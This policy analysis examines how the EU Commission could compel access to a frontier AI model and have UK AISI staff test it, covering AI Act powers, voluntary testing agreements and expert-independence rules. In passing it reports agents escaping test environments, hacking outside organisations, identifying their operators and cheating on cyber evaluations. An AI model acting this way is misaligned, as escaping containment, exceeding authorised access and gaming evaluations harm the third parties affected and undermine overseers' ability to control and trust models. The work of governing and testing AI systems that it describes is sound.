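# When One Government Secures Access to an AI Model and an Ally Runs the Tests

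## Why access to a model and the skill to test it can sit in different governments

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, most of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these models can help a user break into computer networks or work with dangerous pathogens, and since 2023 a growing number of governments have set up bodies to find out how capable the models are in these areas. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluating a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing.

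A government that wants to run such a test needs access to the model and staff who know how to test it, and it can have one without the other. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to models, and it has a few dozen people to use that power. Britain has a much larger testing team but no such power. Allies in this position could divide the work, and parts of such an arrangement already exist. There is no public example yet of a full arrangement, in which one government secures the model and another government's staff test it.

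### What a test requires

Testers rarely receive a copy of the model. More often, the developer gives them a private connection to it for a limited time and decides how much technical information to share. Some tests also require a version that ordinary customers can't use, such as one with its safeguards turned off, so that testers can measure the model's underlying abilities.

The tests take a long time to build. In a review of its first year, Britain's institute, AISI, said it had taken thousands of hours to build its test suites, which cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society. Some of the material is secret. A state body can draw on what its intelligence and defence agencies know about real weapons programmes or intrusions, which is one of the advantages AISI claimed for government testers in 2024. A company cannot easily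 get that knowledge, and an allied government may not have it either.

The tester's computing budget can affect the results. Many current tests have a model work as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal, and an agent with a larger computing budget can try more approaches before it stops. Work that AISI published in 2026 showed that raising the usual cap on computing changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A tester with a small budget may therefore judge a model harmless because the test ended too early.

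Testers also need a place to work that keeps outsiders away from the model and the model away from the outside world. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent into a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. Later that year, the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. By October it had tightened its security and said that work remained.

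### Two assets and three roles

Access authority is the power or standing to obtain a model for testing. It can come from a law, an agreement with the developer, or control over the model's export. Technical capacity is the staff, test methods, computing power and secure facilities that a government needs to test a model well.

The access holder is the government that obtains the model. The testing government is the one whose staff run the tests. The home government is that of the country where the developer has its base, and it may be neither of the other two. A single government can fill several roles. In April 2026, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, Britain was both access holder and testing government, and the United States was the home government. If the Commission obtained an American model and asked British staff to test it,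 each role would fall to a different party. (The EU is not a state, but the Commission holds the relevant powers and the terms fit it well enough.)

Four bodies recur throughout the subject:

- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the change of name in a letter to a parliamentary committee as a matter of focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. It is not a regulator.
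- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Department of Commerce. Since June 2026 the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists the power to evaluate models, to request information from their providers and to apply sanctions. It also lists six units, several of which promote AI in fields such as robotics and health.
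- The international network of institutes dates from 2024 and had ten founding members, the EU among them. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change that UK AISI's director described in Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. Its meetings, such as one in Seoul in July 2026, deal with evaluation practice.

### London and Brussels compared

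Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that UK AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, AISI's parent department, gives a newer figure of over 100 technical staff. The UK government (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

The AI Office looks comparable to UK AISI in size, but only a little over 40 of its more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports these figures from a reply by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, to a member of the European Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36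 in late July. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. Adding those 38 to the existing unit would have roughly doubled it, but a New York Times count from late September, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still gives about 40. Most likely all these numbers describe much the same group, in which case UK AISI has about two and a half technical staff for every person in the Commission's safety unit.

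UK AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Transformer, and the AI Office has a wider set of tasks to fund. DSIT reports that UK AISI also has £240 million in the settlement for the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year.

The gap between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office is widest in completed evaluations. In March 2025, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counted 16 models that UK AISI had evaluated and no technical evaluations by the AI Office. The British figure had passed 30 by December 2025, according to Beaumont. DSIT repeated "more than 30" in July 2026, but the true number is probably higher by now, because UK AISI has published results on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes four or five meetings between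 the Commission and Anthropic that had not produced access to Mythos, at a time when OpenAI was offering access to one of its own models. The AI Office's mandatory powers began only in August, so its record before then reflects a lack of access as well as a lack of staff.

More money would not close the gap quickly. Transformer found that AI Office salaries run from $55,000 to $120,000 on rigid scales, while UK AISI can pay above normal civil service rates. The Commission hires only EU citizens, but UK AISI hires from nearly everywhere. The Commission is also under pressure to balance nationalities and takes months over each appointment. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the post was vacant from June 2024 until December 2025. The Commission recruited one specialist from UK AISI, but at least two people moved the other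 way in 2025.

UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share anything (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the autumn of 2026, a White House request to the developers interrupted UK AISI's early access to models for 17 days.

### How allies could divide the work

In the fullest division of labour, one government would compel access and another would run the tests. The EU and Britain are the obvious pair, since the EU is short of testing skill and Britain is short of power to compel access. This is still an idea, and the Commission's powers are only months old. The closest thing to a plan is a brief by Thurnherr and colleagues. They propose that UK AISI and the EU's AI Office agree on who evaluates which systems and then specialise. UK AISI would lead on new methods and frontier capabilities, and the AI Office on standard frameworks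 and their place in regulation. They add that British work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office apply the Act. They do not propose that the Commission hand over a model, and they list evaluations that need sensitive information or model access among the work the two bodies should do separately.

A looser arrangement starts from voluntary access. A developer gives one government access to a model, and that government brings in an ally. The British and American institutes came close to promising this in April 2024. UK AISI announced an agreement to test models jointly, exchange staff and "share model access". The US Department of Commerce was more guarded and described at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, which would not require anyone to share access. The two institutes later tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI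 together that year. UK AISI describes those exercises as joint evaluations, which is different from one government sharing its access with the other.

Joint teams thus have the best record, at least between London and Washington, whose institutes worked together again in July 2026 to test the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Elsewhere, allies have agreed to share staff, computing power, information and testing methods, but not models. *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from the Canadian industry ministry ISED, provides for secondments and lets the Canadian institute use part of UK AISI's priority allocation on a British research computer. An agreement between Britain and Australia covers information, testing practice and joint research, according to the Australian Government (2026), and MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) reports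 that it also includes staff exchanges. *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, issued in June 2026 and reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, promises exchanges of best practice and expertise. It has no provision for sharing models, and the German minister added that the cooperation respects the competences of the EU AI Office.

The least demanding form is to read an ally's finished report, which governments already do informally. According to CEPA, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Mythos, and it published its findings within a week. Britain's technology secretary then said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A formal version would be mutual recognition, under which one authority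 accepts another's tests in place of its own. Thurnherr and colleagues include it in their table of ideas, but Britain and the EU have not adopted it for frontier models.

### Is dividing the work a good idea?

The first argument for pooling testing is that few experts can do it, and governments compete for them with companies that pay several times as much. If five allies each build a full team, they will mostly hire from one another, as London and Brussels have begun to do. Pooling also saves each ally the thousands of hours that a test suite takes.

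Developers also have an interest in governments sharing tests. CEPA warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes, and a company that faces a separate request from every government has reason to give each one less time and access. One thorough test on behalf of several governments could get more of both from the developer than several hurried tests.

The drawback of relying on an ally's testers is that the ally's troubles can disrupt the testing. In July 2026 the new British government decided to disband DSIT, UK AISI's parent department. Computer Weekly quotes a member of the House of Lords who reckoned that such a change takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models. The peer wanted reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Allies that rely on its results would want the same, but they have no say in the reorganisation. Priorities can also differ,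 and Britain might tolerate a risk that the EU would not. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that specialisation works when both sides benefit equally, and that tools or results shaped by one side's politics leave the other at a disadvantage.

Depending on an ally's tests also has a scientific drawback. Results still vary with choices such as the computing budget, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. While measurement is this unsettled, some duplication is worth funding, because a second team that repeats the work with its own methods may catch an error that everyone would otherwise accept.

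Whether letting an ally run the tests increases the risk of leaks depends on the alternative. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that sharing sensitive material more widely than necessary enlarges the attack surface, meaning the number of points at which an intruder can get in. They are right if the alternative is one government testing alone, but a single well-defended testing site is safer than five governments each having its own connection to the model. UK AISI's own incident suggests that much depends on how well the site is defended, since it happened at the institute with the most practice.

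UK AISI could also lose some of the access through which it built its skill if it tested models for the EU. This difficulty is particular to Britain and the EU, and it may matter more than any of the others. Developers give UK AISI their models because they trust it, partly because it cannot punish them, but the AI Office can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. If British staff tested models on the Commission's behalf, a company might start to worry that anything it showed UK AISI voluntarily could become evidence for the Commission, and share less.

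## How a government obtains a model: voluntary agreements and legal powers

UK AISI and CAISI test models that developers have agreed to provide. The European Commission can also negotiate access, but since August 2026 it can demand a model and fine a company that refuses. The two routes differ most in timing. An agreement can give a government access before release. The Commission can probably demand a model only once it is on the EU market, so to test one before release it still needs the developer's consent, as UK AISI and CAISI do.

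### What developers have agreed to

The fullest public description of a voluntary arrangement is a May 2026 announcement from the US agency NIST, CAISI's parent, titled *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It covers new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before release and continue studying them afterwards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the government's AI plan, so the terms of voluntary access can change with political priorities.

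The announcement sets no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withholding one. The US government can pressure an American company in other ways, including export orders. Its regulators can also compel documents, which may explain what went wrong in an incident, but testers need the model itself to run an evaluation. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

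UK AISI also gets more access than an ordinary customer. AISI explained in its account of the July security incident that it tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. But its position is insecure because the developer decides for each model whether to grant access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only, without first giving it to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes this as the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release tests. Similar American organisations did receive the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared US developers were turning protectionist, and that Anthropic had given no reason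 for its decision.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep their next models from the institute too. That same autumn, a White House request interrupted the institute's early access for 17 days. Britain had no legal remedy in either case. When a developer refuses, UK AISI can ask again or wait for a general release and test the version that customers get. Waiting doesn't work for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic has kept off general sale.

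### Whether an agreement lets an ally in

AISI promised shared model access when it announced its 2024 partnership with the United States, but NIST mentioned neither shared access nor allies when it announced CAISI's 2026 agreements. It referred to evaluators "from across government", which means other American agencies.

A promise between two governments would not be enough to give an ally access to a model, because the developer is not a party to it. The developer provides access on its own terms. If CAISI shared that access with the UK institute without permission, the developer could cut it off or offer less next time. The obvious solution is to name the ally in the agreement with the developer from the start, but neither institute has announced such a clause. For now, the 2024 wording is best read as a statement of intent that still depends on each developer's consent.

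### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The powers relevant to access are in three articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer | To check whether the developer complies with the Act |
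| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate; a demand to reduce a systemic risk requires serious concern arising from an evaluation |

A developer that ignores any of these, or answers an information request with incorrect or misleading material, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

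Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over AI among its examples. Systemic risk is the more useful ground for testing dangerous capabilities, because the Commission does not first have to show that a developer's paperwork falls short. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it evaluates a model. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand about its internal tests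 and safeguards.

Article 92 itself mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can ask for:

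- the model through an interface, or access from inside the company;
- its source code;
- its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, with which someone who has suitable hardware can run it without the developer;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and the list of access types is not exhaustive. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection. A slow connection, like a small computing budget, could make a capable model look weak. More generally, the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

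The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might learn what the government knows about weapons or intrusions, and it could train later models to pass the test.

The Commission can only demand access that suits the objectives of the evaluation, so it would struggle to justify demanding weights when an interface would be enough. The regulation sets no standard deadline. Each decision sets its own, and the developer must then comply "without undue delay".

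Fines also take time. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the company can ask to see the file. A newer model may be out before the case ends. Interim measures are a more immediate threat. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can use them to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A large developer would probably fear this more than a fine, although the Commission has not yet used this power.

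On paper, the Commission can get deeper access to a model than UK AISI or CAISI has publicly described. It has not yet announced a decision using Article 92 to demand a model.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but this means a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory. It would be hard to interpret that as including the tests a developer runs on its own servers before a launch.

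A developer can lose the exclusion without selling anything, because it depends on what has happened to the model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on open platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. Frontier companies, by contrast, can use a finished model internally for months and decide when to put it on the market.

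The Act does apply in one way to the period before a model goes on sale. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can therefore ask how the company tested it beforehand, but this doesn't give anyone a chance to test the model before the public gets it.

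Restricted releases are harder to classify. A model can be on the market without being offered to everyone, because the Act's definition covers any commercial supply for distribution or use in the EU, paid or free. Supplying one European customer might be enough, but supplying only American organisations would not be. After the US government lifted an export restriction on 30 June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. At that point, the Commission would have had a weak claim to Mythos 5 as a product in its own right.

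The Commission might have had a better case through Fable 5, which returned to broad release in the summer. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions. If Fable 5 is on the EU market, the Commission could argue that the underlying model is too, and ask for the access that Anthropic's employees have. Nobody has tested this argument in public. If it fails, developers will have a good deal of control over when the Commission's power applies, and that power will be weakest for the models they consider too dangerous to sell widely.

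### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big cases depend on this exclusion. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

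Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. The Commission takes a broader view. Bot Mutiny, citing the same Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed official who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

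Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, repeats a somewhat different theory that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg. They suggest the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems more promising if the company already sells a model with systemic risk, because it then has a duty to assess risks regardless of the escape. Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exclusion better if the escaped model was a pure research model, and a court may have to decide between the two.

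The outcome matters less for pre-release testing than the publicity suggests. Even if the Commission wins, its own official has conceded that its power would not cover the ordinary case, in which a model stays inside its test environment until launch. If the power begins only when a model escapes, the Commission would gain access after the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

The inquiries also show how cautiously the Commission is using its powers. In November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. In early December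 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, though formal proceedings could open that month or in January. But the Implementing Regulation allows it to use its investigative powers, including the power to demand a model, before proceedings begin.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

The EU has obtained a restricted frontier model once, through negotiation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model.

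The Commission's first meetings with Anthropic stalled, and by early June Commission officials had flown to San Francisco to press their case, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic had declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that after August the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

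Anthropic offered ENISA access around the start of June, but the two sides still had to agree on the conditions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the talks concerned secure access on the European side. According to Financial Times sources cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, another issue was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. An agency that uses a company's model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems may reveal them to the company. Under Article 92, the Commission could at least have ordered Anthropic to disable logging of an official evaluation, but in a negotiation it had to bargain over such terms. The American export restriction in June added to the delay.

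The spokesperson who confirmed the deal on 10 September credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He did not mention a legal demand. The Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect less than six weeks earlier. They may have helped to close the deal, but the Commission has not said so, and the timing alone doesn't show it.

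OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the developer's willingness mattered more than the law. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and that ENISA had access within about a week. Both companies were subject to the same law, and a gap of months is too large for it to explain. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had released its model, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos.

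ENISA also received less than Article 92 provides for. It got Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out, and Techzine reports that the terms limit ENISA to defensive use. That includes finding and fixing weaknesses in European software, but it might not include a full evaluation of what an attacker could do with the model. Neither side has said which configuration ENISA is testing. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, so giving the EU's cybersecurity experts access on these terms may not meet the needs of its regulator.

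The Commission expects to negotiate again. Its July plans include a European blueprint for access to advanced models for cybersecurity and a secure testing platform, which Techzine says should be ready by the end of 2026. The Commission says it also wants an EU evaluation capacity operating in 2027. These measures would remove some of the practical objections that slowed the talks with Anthropic, but they would not oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

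### Britain's plans for a statute

Britain has no comparable power and is unlikely to get one soon. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not yet produced an AI bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. In December, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first.

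Parliament could require any company that sells AI in Britain to give UK AISI its next model a set number of weeks before launch, which the EU's statute does not do. Enforcing this against an American developer would be difficult, because the model, the staff and the servers may all be in the United States, and the company could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. The institute would also lose some goodwill among developers, though this matters less after September 2026, when goodwill was not enough to get it access to Mythos 5.1.

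## How access can lawfully be passed to another government's testers

A government with access to a model still needs a legal basis for letting an ally's staff use it. Nobody has publicly tried this with a model obtained under the AI Act, so the law is easiest to examine through a hypothetical case. Suppose the Commission suspects that an American model on sale in the EU can help people break into computer networks, and uses Article 92 to demand access to it. The Commission's staff lack the right tests, so it asks UK AISI to test the model in London, and the British government agrees.

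In this hypothetical case, the Commission could probably appoint British testers. Its legal position would be stronger if it appointed named people rather than the institute, and it would have few ways to punish a leak in London. EU law is also not the only constraint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that data laws and export controls can bar foreign auditors from remote access to a domestic AI system, whatever the auditors' own governments have agreed.

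### Can a government institute be an "independent expert"?

Article 92(2) allows the European Commission to "appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf". The experts must meet the criteria in Article 68(2), which also apply to the Act's scientific panel. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* page lists them as expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. "Provider" is the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Neither article mentions nationality or requires independence from governments. They also don't define "expert", so it is unclear whether an organisation can be one.

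The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 suggests that the Commission can appoint an organisation as an expert. Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a developer, and most of those terms make little sense for a single person. Article 4 also lets the Commission hire experts through public procurement, where the bidders are usually organisations. However, every expert must make the same declaration of interest as a member of the scientific panel, and that declaration covers close family, which suggests an individual. These rules are consistent if the Commission appoints an organisation and each person who does the work signs a declaration.

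It is harder to say whether the organisation can belong to a foreign state. The best argument against it comes from an amending law in force since 27 July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law gives the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. Under the new Article 75a(7), the AI Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors, as well as experts and investigators from member states' authorities if those authorities agree. EU legislators therefore listed government staff separately from independent experts, and included only staff from member states. In the hypothetical case, a developer could argue that "independent experts" in Article 92(2) means people outside government.

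That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Article 75a concerns systems, not models, and legislators left Article 92 unchanged when they added Article 75a. Article 68(2) requires independence from developers, and it would be odd to exclude experts for being on the public payroll, as many European university researchers are. A court could accept or reject an institute inside a British government department. It would have more trouble rejecting individual members of the institute's staff, who are experts by any ordinary meaning of the word.

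UK AISI could run the hypothetical test and report its findings, but only the Commission could decide whether the risk justified ordering the developer to change or withdraw the model. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has barred the EU institutions from delegating wide discretion to outside bodies.

### Routes to an appointment

The Commission's quickest route is to appoint members of the scientific panel, which Article 4(2) lets it do directly. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission reports that it recruited 60 experts, the legal maximum.

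The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. On a panel of 60, at most 12 members could be nationals of other countries, including Britain. A French researcher at UK AISI would count towards the European four-fifths, because the rule concerns nationality rather than employment. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and when the Commission dismisses one, it normally picks a replacement from a reserve list. It could not simply add a British cyber specialist for a particular case.

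The panel also suits individuals better than teams. The European Commission's (2025) call for members was open to non-EU nationals, but only if they applied in a personal capacity. The panel's rules forbid members to delegate their responsibilities, so in the hypothetical case, a member who worked at UK AISI could not pass the evaluation to colleagues. A serious cyber evaluation takes a team, a large computing budget and test suites that belong to the institute. Article 68(4) also bars members from taking instructions from anyone in their panel work, which is awkward for a civil servant. Article 92(2) applies only the criteria in Article 68(2) to outside experts, so civil servants would fit better outside the panel.

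The regulation sets no nationality quota for two other routes. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest, which it may use to create a standing list from which it can later choose experts without another selection. It can also run a procurement. However, the Commission could set criteria in the call that exclude foreign officials. For the hypothetical case, the standing list is the most practical route, because the Commission could settle whether UK AISI or its staff qualify before it urgently needed to test a model.

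### Is UK AISI independent of the developers?

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. UK AISI would almost certainly have contracts to declare, because a private connection to an unreleased model normally comes with binding terms on confidentiality and use, and those terms are a contract even if no money changes hands. A memorandum that neither side can enforce is probably not a "contractual relationship".

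That contract would not disqualify the institute, because the Commission only has to take it into account. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected that this requirement was too weak. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The draft also left out research funding, computing access, advisory posts and institutional dependence. Uuk proposed excluding anyone who currently has such ties to any developer. The Commission did not adopt this rule, which would probably have excluded UK AISI, but it did add the declaration of interest that was missing from the draft.

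The AI Office has been working on a related question, the independence of evaluators hired by developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office wants such evaluators to be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission made clear in its call for participants that the workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints, but the standard is a reasonable one to borrow. UK AISI does well on managerial and financial independence, because developers neither manage nor fund it.

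Operational influence is the weak point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe UK AISI's operating model as centered on keeping pre-release access to the most advanced models, which gives the institute a reason to go easy on developers whose next models it wants to test. In response, UK AISI can point to unwelcome findings it has published, such as its July report of cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. The Commission could reasonably accept that answer, though it should probably ask for the institute's access agreements first.

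Testers' ties to AI companies also need checking. A British tester who left OpenAI six months ago may be the best person for the job but also the easiest to challenge. Uuk wanted no restrictions on past ties until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified, and stricter rules after that.

The Commission must also take into account any previous appointment to conduct evaluations on its behalf, presumably because a regular contractor could come to depend on the Commission's work. This would cause trouble for a lasting partnership in which Britain regularly tests for the EU. In the hypothetical case, each evaluation by UK AISI would give a developer another reason to object to the next one.

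### What the developer could do

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the draft regulation gave developers no formal way to object to an expert. The final version lets a developer submit reasoned observations that an expert fails the criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove it. Developers still have no veto, and the test can continue while the Commission considers the complaint. The regulation also cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, an error that lawyers might try to exploit.

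In the hypothetical case, the developer could not object simply because Britain is a foreign state, since that is not one of the criteria. It would have to argue that British officials lack independence or objectivity. CCIA Europe raised another concern that applies directly to UK AISI, which is that an expert who evaluates several competing developers could leak secrets from one to another. The final regulation still allows the same expert to evaluate competitors. Banning this would make it hard to use any experienced government tester, because such testers gained their experience by working with several developers.

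A lawsuit would worry the Commission more. The developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision demanding access and to suspend it in the meantime. To win a suspension, the developer would have to show a risk of serious harm that a later judgment could not repair. Losing trade secrets is a good example of such harm, and the prospect of sending those secrets outside the EU would strengthen the developer's case.

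The Commission could reduce this risk by carefully drafting its decision demanding access. Under the regulation, that decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access. If the Commission named the experts in it and stated that they would connect from London, the developer would have less room to argue that it owed access only to officials in Brussels. The Commission would also have to explain why the location suited the evaluation, and it would need a better reason than convenience to send the weights.

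### What the British testers would owe the Commission

Appointed experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and maintain appropriate security protocols throughout the appointment. They must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which binds the EU's own staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, any person or organisation involved in applying the Act must keep information confidential. Article 78(2) requires strong cybersecurity and that data be deleted once it is no longer needed, and the implementing regulation extends these duties to appointed experts.

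On paper, then, the British testers would owe much the same secrecy as Commission officials, which could put them in a difficult position at home. Suppose they found that the model could break into software used by British hospitals. Because they would have learned this while working for the Commission, they could not simply pass it to British ministers or intelligence agencies. They also could not keep the data after the evaluation to improve UK AISI's own tests. Britain should accept the job only with a clause that lets its testers pass on urgent warnings, and the Commission would have to reconcile that clause with Article 78.

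### Which courts could enforce secrecy

The EU rules themselves penalise a careless expert only mildly. The Commission may end the expert's appointment, and it may dismiss a member of the scientific panel. A British civil servant who lost a temporary EU appointment would still have a job in London. The AI Act's large fines for withholding a model apply to developers.

If the hypothetical test led to a leak, the developer might begin by suing the EU. Under Article 340 of the same treaty, the EU must pay for damage that its institutions or servants cause in the performance of their duties. It is unclear whether a foreign expert counts as a "servant", but the developer could also blame the Commission for choosing the expert or supervising the work badly. The Commission therefore has reason to demand an indemnity from Britain before handing anything over.

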